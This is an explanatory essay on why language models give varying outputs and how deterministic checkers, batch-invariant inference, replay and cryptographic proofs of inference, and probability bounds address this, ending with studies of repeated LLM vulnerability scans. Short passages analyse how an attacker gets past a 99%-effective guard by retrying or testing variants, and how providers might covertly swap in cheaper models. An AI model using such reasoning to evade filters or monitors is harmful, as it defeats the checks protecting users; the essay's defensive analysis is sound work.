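# Checking the varying output of language models with deterministic checkers

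## What do generator, checker and non-determinism mean here?

A large language model is a program that continues text. When people ask it the same question twice, it often gives different answers. This hardly matters for a letter or a summary, but it matters in security work, much of which consists of checks, such as whether a program contains a flaw or whether a planned action obeys a policy. People who run such a check expect the same input to get the same verdict next month, and on an auditor's machine as well as their own. A program is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input. Language models, as people usually run them, are non-deterministic.

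A *generator* proposes something, such as an answer, a proof or a piece of code, and a *checker* accepts or rejects it. A language model can do either job, but variation in its output has very different consequences in each.

### How a language model writes

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 100,000. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) works through one step with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising the constant *e* to each score gives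 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing these by their sum, 11.22, gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Two independent runs would therefore agree on this word only about half the time (0.659² + 0.242² + 0.099² ≈ 0.50), and every later word depends on the words before it. The software can instead take the most probable token at every step, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This removes the random draw, but other causes of variation remain.

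Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) put the same idea formally in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a study of filters on model output. They define a generator as a function of two inputs: the prompt, or the text the user supplies, and a seed, which stands for all the random choices. Together, the two inputs determine the output, but the user normally sees only the prompt, so one visible input has many possible outputs. Their checker, which they call a guard, takes no seed, and its verdict depends only on the prompt and the proposed output.

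### A factoring example

Suppose someone asks a language model to write N = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 (2⁶⁷ − 1) as a product of two smaller whole numbers. One run might produce a pair with a few wrong digits, another the claim that N is prime, and a third the pair 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Multiplying a pair shows whether it is right, and the product of the last pair is N. The result of this check doesn't depend on whether the model learned the factors from its training text or guessed them by luck.

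Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand on one side of a blackboard, multiplied its two factors on the other, and sat down without having spoken. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but the audience could check the multiplication without knowing how he had found them.

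A program can do the audience's job in a few lines. It reads two numbers, tests that each is greater than 1, multiplies them and compares the product with N. The *specification* is the exact statement of what a right answer must satisfy. Here, the answer must be two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is N. The condition that both be greater than 1 is easy to forget. Without it, a checker that follows the specification correctly will accept 1 and N, which is a useless answer.

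A checker is *sound* if it never accepts anything that fails the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects anything that meets it. Accepting a wrong pair is a *false accept*, and rejecting a right one is a *false reject*. A program that multiplies exactly is both sound and complete. If it refused any number longer than ten digits, it would still be sound but no longer complete, because it would reject Cole's factors, the larger of which has twelve digits. Since a sound checker accepts only correct pairs, it must reject every incorrect one. *Soundness and completeness*, an introductory text, makes the same point about a program that tests whether a number is prime.

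Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A guard that blocks every output is sound, as Amer and colleagues point out, and a checker that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful. When a designer cannot fully achieve both, a checker meant to keep bad results out should stay sound. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system of this kind, in which AI agents wrote checkers for the answers of automated solvers. Those checkers may reject a correct answer, which reduces the number of results they can certify but never lets a false one through. A rejection certifies nothing, just as rejecting one pair of proposed factors does not show whether N is prime.

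Some sources define "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways. According to *Program Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, a sound analysis finds all bugs of a given category and a complete one reports only real bugs. In the coding guidelines of SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a complete tool misses no violation and a sound one raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, clears up most of the confusion by defining an analysis as sound if whatever it claims is true. Soundness then means no false alarms if the claim is "this program has a race" (two threads interfering with each other over shared data), and no missed type errors if the claim is "this program is well-typed". A checker that accepts a proposal claims that the proposal meets the specification, so for such a checker soundness means no false accepts.

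### Certificates and the trusted base

Cole's two factors also proved that N is not prime, which Lucas had shown by harder means. Extra evidence that makes a claim easy to check is called a *certificate*. A number's factors are an obvious certificate that it is not prime, but there is no obvious certificate that a number is prime, so mathematicians had to devise proofs of primality that a program can check quickly.

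Security claims have the same asymmetry. Philipp observes that a solver that finds an attack path can print it for anyone to inspect. If the solver reports that no attack path exists, there is nothing to inspect, and a wrong report gives false assurance. The remedy is to have the solver also write out a proof, in steps small enough for a simple program to check.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for us to rely on an accepted result. For the factoring checker, it comprises the multiplication routine, the code that reads the digits and prints the verdict, the compiler, the processor, and the specification. The main advantage of this arrangement is that the trusted base excludes the generator. Philipp's published list for the solver checkers includes compilers, a few programs that read input files, and the human review of the specifications, but none of the AI agents that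 wrote the code and the proofs. If a language model is used as the checker, it becomes part of the trusted base.

### Deterministic and correct

A calculator that always answers 5 to 2 + 2 is deterministic, and running it again will not reveal the error.

The factoring checker could fail in this way. Many programming languages store a whole number in 64 binary digits, and some silently drop any digits that do not fit. N is 67 ones in binary. A careless checker in such a language would compare only the last 64 digits of each number, so it would accept 3 and 6,148,914,691,236,517,205, whose product is 2⁶⁴ − 1, or 64 ones in binary. It would accept this pair every time, although N is not divisible by 3.

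Conversely, a checker can use random numbers and still be reliable. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a standard example. The checker receives three square tables of zeros and ones, A, B and C, and must test the claim that A times B equals C in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0). Multiplying A by B in full is slow, so the checker draws a random column *v* of zeros and ones, computes B*v*, then A(B*v*), and compares the result with C*v*. If C is right, the two always agree. If C is wrong, the difference between AB and C has at least one row that is not all zeros, and multiplying that row by a random *v* gives 0 exactly half the time. A single test therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and the probability that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

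That bound holds for every wrong C, including one that an adversary chose. A language model acting as judge has no such bound. It may confidently favour wrong answers on some recognisable group of cases, as the same paper notes, and a good average score does not rule this out. A checker most needs a guarantee about false accepts. Determinism is separately useful because it lets other people repeat a verdict and trace a disputed one to its cause.

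### The checkers in use

Few security requirements are as easy to state as a factorisation, and checkers differ considerably in how much their acceptance guarantees. A *test suite* is a set of inputs with the results a program should give for them. A failed test proves that something is wrong, as the lecture slides *Static Analysis* note, but a pass guarantees nothing about untested inputs. A *static analyser* examines a program without running it, for example to find places where it might divide by zero. Most static analysers miss some bugs or report some that do not exist, and many do both.

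*Fuzzing* means running a program on many machine-made inputs to find one that makes it fail. Fuzzers often run with *sanitizers*, which are memory-error detectors that the compiler builds into the program. A sanitizer stops the program when, for example, it reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. An input that triggers such a stop is a certificate that the program has a bug, because anyone with the same program can run it on that input and see it stop.

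An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a logical formula about, for example, integers or strings of bits and reports whether any values make it true. Program verifiers rely heavily on these solvers. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, translates a program and its specification into formulas and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every one, meaning that z3 found no way for the program to break its specification.

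In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language and the software checks each step. A small part of the software, the *kernel*, makes the final decision, so mistakes in the much larger remainder should not let a bad proof through. *Automation and Validation* (2025) acknowledges that an AI could write an incorrect proof, but says that the proof assistant will then reject it. Writing these proofs by hand takes a lot of work. In *Prediction*, an essay on the future of software verification, Kleppmann (2025) cites the operating-system kernel seL4, whose 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle to prove correct. People now hope that language models can write such proofs instead.

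### The two positions

Some researchers think a checker built on a language model inherits the model's unpredictability, which makes it unsuitable for security checks. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still leaves an attacker the 1% of cases where it fails. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) decided against using a language model to judge incident-response plans because it would add a second non-deterministic layer of decision.

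The other side answers that the generator may vary freely, as long as a separate, fixed checker decides what to accept. Kleppmann thinks nonsense in a machine-written proof does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Philipp could not reproduce the agents' output by running them again, but anyone can use a single laptop to re-check what they built, and that check is deterministic.

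These positions are closer than they sound, because Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a model as the checker, while Kleppmann defends using one to make proposals. Christodorescu and colleagues also want deterministic information from outside the model to correct its decisions. *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, an essay defending the use of language models to write software, likewise recommends detailed specifications, tests and feedback rather than trusting their raw output. It compares the models' non-determinism to the unpredictable timing of threads and caches, which engineers have long known how to contain.

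The disagreement is over how much security work a fixed checker can cover. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a request to "fix the authentication bug". A model has to guess which authentication system the user means, what would count as fixed, and which security properties the change must preserve. Until someone specifies these exactly, a fixed checker has nothing to compare the answer with.

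## Why does a model answer differently each time, and which checks does that break?

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. In the earlier example, the probability of "cat" after "The dog chased" is 0.66 at temperature 1. At 0.5, the gaps between the scores double and the probability rises to 0.86, while at 2 the gaps halve and the probability falls to 0.50. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, so engineers use "temperature zero" to mean always choosing that token.

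A user who wants repeatable random draws can fix the seed instead, because a computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that gives the same numbers for the same seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most modern inference software, which runs finished models, adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Fixing the seed makes the added numbers the same in every run, so the same scores always lead to the same token.

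Hosted models' outputs vary even with these settings, either of which should make a model deterministic. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) configured five commercially hosted models to be deterministic and ran them ten times on eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs. The gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%, presumably because different runs got different questions wrong. The paper measures agreement both on the full text and on the extracted answer alone. Agreement on the answer matters more for a security check, because a report's wording can change while its verdict stays the same. The changes in accuracy show that the answers varied too, not just the wording.

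### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately where the decimal point goes. Every addition rounds its result to that many digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

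Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The post also reports that eight numbers whose exact sum is zero gave 102 different results, all tiny, when added in 10,000 random orders.

A model's scores are computed with very long sums, and changing the order of addition changes their last digits. Most models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work at once and may finish in an unpredictable order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the steps that produce text normally contain no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, so the finishing order is not the cause of the variation, though many engineers blamed it. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times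 on one GPU gives the same result to the last bit.

The variation comes from other people's requests. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together in a batch, which is much more efficient than handling them one at a time. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, so each core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add the partial results at the end. This adds the same numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, with individual products as large as a million.

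Such differences pass through the model's layers and slightly alter the final scores. Usually this has no effect, because the highest-scoring token leads by a wide margin. But if two tokens have scores of, say, 14.2031 and 14.2029, a change in the fourth decimal place can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured how quickly outputs diverge after the first differing token. They ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. The first few hundred tokens were often identical, and some outputs matched to the end. But once a single token differed, most pairs of outputs had almost nothing in common from that point on.

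A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers, so its operator can fairly call it deterministic. But a customer controls only one of those requests, and the others can affect the answer. In Amer and colleagues' terms, everyone else's traffic is part of the seed, and the customer can neither see nor set it.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs also changes the answers at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, because a rounding difference in an early step can change all the steps that follow. Karvonen and colleagues mention a further cause in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. These sub-networks can have limited capacity,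 so which ones process a token may depend on what else is in the batch.

### What it costs to make a model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

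The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The company rewrote the three kinds of GPU routine that compute long sums to do this, which makes them *batch-invariant*. For example, a routine that used to split a sum of 1,000 terms into four equal pieces, or more or fewer depending on the load, now always splits it into three pieces of 256 terms and one of 232. With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

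The repeatable method is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

Gond and colleagues object that every customer then gets slower service because a few need repeatable answers. In their test, SGLang generated 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the combined speed dropped to about 415 tokens a second.

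LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, in whatever batches the load produces, but doesn't send them to the user immediately. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, it recomputes those positions in a single pass. This pass always has the same shape, so it adds numbers in the same order each time. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token there, discards the rest and continues generating from that point. It also overwrites its stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones, because rounding differences left in them could change a later token. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second. Rollbacks are rare enough to make this method worthwhile. In the worst of eight workloads, when every request had to be repeatable, the system had to generate about 11% of the tokens again.

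LLM-42 uses a fixed checker on a generator whose output varies. The checker tests only whether each token matches the one the standard computation produces, so false statements can pass.

All these methods also require the model, the software and the type of GPU to stay the same. A customer of a hosted service usually can't verify any of the three.

### Checks that work by replay

*Replay* means checking a computation by running it again and comparing the results. With deterministic software, a mismatch proves that something changed. People would like to use replay to confirm that a provider ran the language model it claims to have run.

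Providers can save money by running something other than what the customer expects. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this without the customer seeing, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, cutting the hidden reasoning short, or storing the parameters with fewer digits (*quantization*). Providers also make honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. Such changes or bugs could make a security scanner that depends on a hosted model lose findings, even if the security team has changed nothing.

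Exact replay fails here because it rejects honest providers. In the Feynman experiment, no answer accounted for more than 7.8% of the runs, so a checker that required two honest runs to match in full would wrongly reject the provider more than 92% of the time.

One response is to give every validator the same hardware and software as the generator. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, propose that several such validators each recompute a few random segments of an answer. Regenerating the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.59 seconds, compared with 32.13 seconds for the whole answer. If a cheat has altered 2 of 20 segments and each validator checks one at random, a single validator misses the alteration with probability 0.9, and 20 independent validators all miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, or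 about 12%. The method is confined to closed settings because it requires identical equipment. Chong and colleagues also point out that it doesn't detect false statements by the model, since it only confirms which model ran and on what input.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates differences between the provider's and the verifier's equipment. The two share a random seed, and the verifier has its own trusted copy of the model. The verifier runs the provider's finished text through this copy in one pass, which is faster than generating a new answer. For each position, the pass gives the model's scores for the possible next tokens, based on the preceding text. The verifier adds the random numbers from the shared seed to these scores to find which token the provider should have chosen.

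Suppose "cat", "ball" and "car" again have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the seed adds −0.30, 0.66 and 0.20 to them. The totals are 1.70, 1.66 and 0.30, so the verifier's choice would be "cat". If the provider's text has "ball", the gap is 0.04, which rounding might explain. If it has "car", the gap is 1.40, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest. Because the verifier follows the provider's text, one flipped token counts as one small mismatch and doesn't distort later comparisons.

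More than 98% of honest providers' tokens exactly matched the verifier's. Token-DiFR detected a model quantized to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 means perfect separation of honest from altered runs, and 0.5 means guessing). Subtler changes were harder to detect. The verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's intermediate results were stored less precisely. On one of the three models tested, with honest runs pooled from different GPUs, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0.

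A related method, Activation-DiFR, can detect 4-bit quantization from as few as two tokens, but the provider must also send compressed records of the model's internal values. The method does not check how the tokens were sampled, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run the right model over it afterwards and send matching records.

Both methods are statistical, so they still produce some false accepts and false rejects. Token-DiFR needs no shared seed at temperature zero, so anyone can already use it to test a provider of an open-weight model. But if customers test only at temperature zero, a dishonest provider could serve the proper model at that setting and a cheaper one the rest of the time. The larger limitation is that the verifier needs the model's parameters, which customers of closed models don't have.

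### Cryptographic proofs of the run

Providers of closed models can use a cryptographic method instead. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, and sends a reply with a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof is a certificate for the run that a fixed program can check without repeating the computation.

Until recently, this took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At one pass per token, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken about 18 days. By November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) had reported proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing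 the tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system with the same purpose that also keeps the parameters secret. Pogorelec (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a given stretch of 1,024 tokens.

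Rounding is also a problem for exact proofs, which need a computation with exactly one right result. Floating-point inference doesn't have one, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider must serve that version. On a standard collection of text, its top token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. The loss is smaller on complete tasks. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the parameters, so Solberg intends the current system for open-weight models.

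Song leaves the floating-point model unchanged and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation fall within the expected rounding error. This makes the guarantee looser. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

### Bounding the probability of a bad output

A team that has chosen a model, and trusts that it is the one running, may want to know how often it will break a rule. Running the model a hundred times gives an estimate. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds instead. This is possible because the model assigns a definite probability to every possible next token after any given text, and only the draw from those probabilities is random.

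The method handles rules that stay broken once a text breaks them, such as "Never use the delete command". "The answer must be a full date" doesn't qualify, because the text fails the rule only until the date is complete. The designer can often rephrase rules like this, in this case as "the text so far can still become a full date".

In the paper's small example, a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens must write a command to list the files in a folder. The command must not delete files, change permissions or read the system's password file. BEAVER starts with the probabilities of the first token. Forbidden tokens have a total probability of 0.1, so the probability of a safe command is at most 0.9. The model stops immediately, which is harmless, with probability 0.01, so the probability of a safe command is at least 0.01. BEAVER then repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished text and gets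 the probabilities of its next token. Finished safe texts raise the lower bound, and forbidden continuations reduce the upper bound. After ten steps, the bounds are 0.7 and 0.8. Ordinary sampling needed 34 steps to draw ten commands, several of them duplicates, which only narrowed the probability to between 0.448 and 0.93.

Suresh and colleagues also tested four real models on 204 unfinished pieces of Rust code, using a prompt that encouraged insecure completions. They counted a case as risky if the upper bound showed that the model breaks the rule more than a tenth of the time. At that rate, ten independent runs have at least a 65% chance of producing a violation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER showed that 86 cases were risky, while sampling with the same budget of 100 steps showed this for only 2.

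Each bound applies to only one prompt. The Rust completions were at most 32 tokens long, about two or three lines. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many hosted services do not provide in full. The Rust test counted a completion as safe if a particular pattern-matching detector found nothing, so an insecure line that the detector misses counts as safe. The bounds also treat the computed probabilities as exact, although rounding shifts them slightly from run to run. These shifts matter little for a bound of 0.8 but could matter for a claim that something never happens.

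### What a repeatable model would gain a security team

If a model were perfectly repeatable, with its parameters, software and hardware all frozen, a colleague could rerun a scan and get the same report word for word. An engineer who edited the instructions would know that any change in the findings came from the edit and not from the server's load. Gond and colleagues list safety audits and regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work, among the jobs that need this repeatability.

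The report could still be wrong, because batch-invariant routines make the model repeat one of its possible answers whether or not that answer is true. The team would also lose a warning sign, since disagreement between repeated scans of the same code shows that the verdict is unreliable. A repeatable model gives the same unreliable verdict each time unless someone varies the seed.

Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. Renaming a variable, adding a comment or rewording the question creates a new input, and the verdict may change. Such edits can shift the scores much further than rounding does. Code under development changes daily, so a scanner seldom receives the same input twice. An attacker with access to the same model could even benefit from repeatability by privately testing variants of a malicious program until one passed. That variant would then pass every time the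 team scanned it with the instructions the attacker had used.

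## Do security checkers built on language models inherit the unpredictability?

The case against using a language model as a security checker rests on four premises. First, the model's verdict is itself randomly sampled. Second, a check that decides whether code may be released must give the same code the same verdict every time. Third, when a finding disappears from a report, people assume that someone has fixed the flaw. Fourth, an attacker who fails once can try again.

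### The four premises

A language model samples its verdict token by token, like any other text. Many recent scanners are *agents*, in which the model also samples its decisions about which files to open, what to search for and when to stop. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), bounds the chance that two runs follow the same path, which requires every decision to come out the same way in both. If each decision has at most a 99% chance of matching, and a scan involves 200 decisions, the chance that the two runs match is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

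Runs that take different paths can still produce the same report. The survey recommends merging duplicate findings, sorting the rest in a fixed order and taking severity ratings from a table instead of asking the model. This removes differences in presentation, but a flaw that one run missed will still be absent from that run's report.

A *gate* is a check that code must pass before a team merges or releases it. A gate whose verdict varies behaves like a flaky test, which passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed anything. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that developers may be unable to tell a real defect from a chance result of sampling. A natural response to a flaky test is to run it again. If a gate catches a certain flaw 80% of the time, a well-meaning developer who runs it up to three times, stopping at the first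 pass, has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of letting the flaw through.

Systems that track vulnerabilities often treat a finding that is missing from the latest scan as fixed, according to Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), but a model may have overlooked it. When a later scan finds the flaw again, the system sends developers a second ticket for it. *Agentic Security* reports that two customers independently got different numbers of findings from repeated scans, although neither the code nor the model version had changed.

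### A filter that stops 99% of attempts

Suppose a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.99, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The probability that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 63%. An attacker needs only 69 attempts for an even chance of getting one through. This is why Christodorescu and colleagues are not satisfied with a guard that is right 99% of the time.

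The calculation applies only if the attacker gets a hundred tries and nobody reacts to the failures. If a service locks an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker's chance falls to 4.9%, although someone with twenty accounts still gets a hundred tries. A contributor to an open-source project leaves a public record of every rejected change, which makes a hundred attempts hard to hide.

The attempts must also be independent, and a filter's measured success rate doesn't show whether they are. If testers run many different attacks once each, a filter that stops every attack 99% of the time can score 99%, and so can one that always stops 99 out of 100 attacks and always lets the other through. If an attacker picks one of these attacks at random and repeats it a hundred times, the chance of getting through at least once is 63% against the first filter but 1% against the second. To tell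 which kind of filter is on offer, a buyer needs results from running the same attacks many times.

An attacker therefore gains nothing by resubmitting a blocked input to a fixed filter, but can still search for a variant that passes. If one variant in a hundred gets through, an attacker who tries a hundred unrelated variants has the same 63% chance of at least one success. A team could also make resubmission useless with a varying model by storing its verdict on each input and reusing it.

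### What repeated scans have found

The earliest detailed evidence concerns models that are now obsolete. *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on four short programs, two with a flaw and two with the flaw repaired, ten times each with six different prompts. At the recommended temperature of 0.2, every model changed its answer on at least one test. At temperature zero, three of the five best models gave consistent answers on every test, but two, including GPT-4, did not.

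The models that gave repeatable answers were no better at finding flaws. With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 never reported a flaw in ten runs on a C program that writes past the end of its memory, or in ten runs on the repaired version, while Code Llama reported a flaw every time for both. Ullah and colleagues also found that renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could cause even the most advanced models of the time to give wrong answers in 17% to 26% of cases.

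Later studies used whole applications. Semgrep, which sells a rule-based scanner, tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 11 open-source web applications. To measure repeatability, it ran the same prompt three times on each of three applications, looking only for missing permission checks that let one user reach another's data. On one application the runs returned 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Claude Code had found ten real flaws of this type in that application in Semgrep's main test, so the run with three findings missed at least seven real flaws. Three applications and one type of flaw are a small sample, but larger studies have since found the same pattern.

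In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times with each of six set-ups, for 300 scans in total. Five set-ups were versions of Claude, and the sixth was Snyk Code, a rule-based scanner sold by the researchers' employer, Snyk. Snyk Code's 44 findings served as the reference list, so its perfect score shows only that it gives the same findings on every run. Of the 158 Claude findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, 22 appeared in all five and 80 appeared in only one.

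Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted findings. They matched a finding to the list if it named the right type of flaw, regardless of location. They treated findings that weren't on the list as the same only if the type, file and line all agreed. If a model reported the same flaw at line 40 in one run and line 43 in the next, it would therefore look consistent if the flaw was on the list. Otherwise, the flaw would count as two findings that each appeared only once. Snyk (2026) warns, in the version of the study on its website, that other ways of matching would change the percentages.

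The models also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 findings that were not on the list, 37 of which appeared in only one run. Claude Opus 4.6 at the same effort produced five, all of which appeared in at least two runs.

A flaw reported in every run was not necessarily real. In one application, all 25 Claude runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets a user smuggle commands into a database, but the function only prints the command and never sends it to a database. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and the researchers think this one is probably real.

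Confirmed flaws vary between runs too, not just doubtful findings. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran each model twice and kept only the findings that survived the researchers' review. Of all the flaws found in either run, 35% to 83% appeared in both, depending on the model. A single run therefore found, on average, about 68% to 91% of the two runs' combined total.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 published vulnerabilities, giving each model four passes at each one. A report counted only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the published vulnerability. When a model found a vulnerability in at least one pass, it missed it in at least one other pass 62% of the time. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI-based scanning and so has the opposite commercial interest from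 Snyk and Semgrep.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), a study from two Berlin universities, also found variation. It tested six models on four WordPress plugins (add-ons for a common website program), each with one known flaw, using five prompts and running everything three times. Depending on the model, all three runs gave the same answer about whether the flaw was there in 50% to 95% of cases. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had the most cases in which all three runs missed the flaw, so a high consistency score can be misleading.

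Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, isolated the variation that comes from the model's judgement. Their system, built at IBM Research, uses an ordinary program to list the places in a codebase that resemble past vulnerabilities, and a model then judges each place. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python library for images, ten times with the model GPT-5 mini. The model received the same 8,115 places in the same batches each time. The number of places reported as flawed was fairly steady, between 125 and 147 per run, but the places themselves differed from run to run. Of the 243 different places reported across the ten runs, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

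The model gave the same verdict in every run for 93% of the 8,115 places, but nearly all of those verdicts were "harmless". The 93% is therefore weak evidence that the model is reliable, because a scanner that labelled every place harmless would be consistent 100% of the time.

### Does running the scan again cure it?

If a model finds a flaw half the time, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. With seven runs, the chance falls below 1%. On this reasoning, unpredictability is only a matter of cost, since a team can make the chance of a miss as small as it wants by paying for more runs.

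The calculation is wrong when "half the time" is an average across easier and harder flaws. Suppose a model catches half of a set of flaws 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. Its average is still 50%, but the probability that five runs all miss a randomly chosen flaw is (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵)/2, or 8.5%. Nearly all of that comes from the harder flaws, because if one run misses a harder flaw, the next will probably miss it too.

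In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Simecek, Čadek and Buran (2026) measured how far real runs depart from independence. All three belong to the HoF-Bench team at AISLE. They ran each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 published vulnerabilities, for 25,000 runs in all. They deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models sometimes find and sometimes miss, so their results describe how repeated runs behave on such flaws but can't show how common they are.

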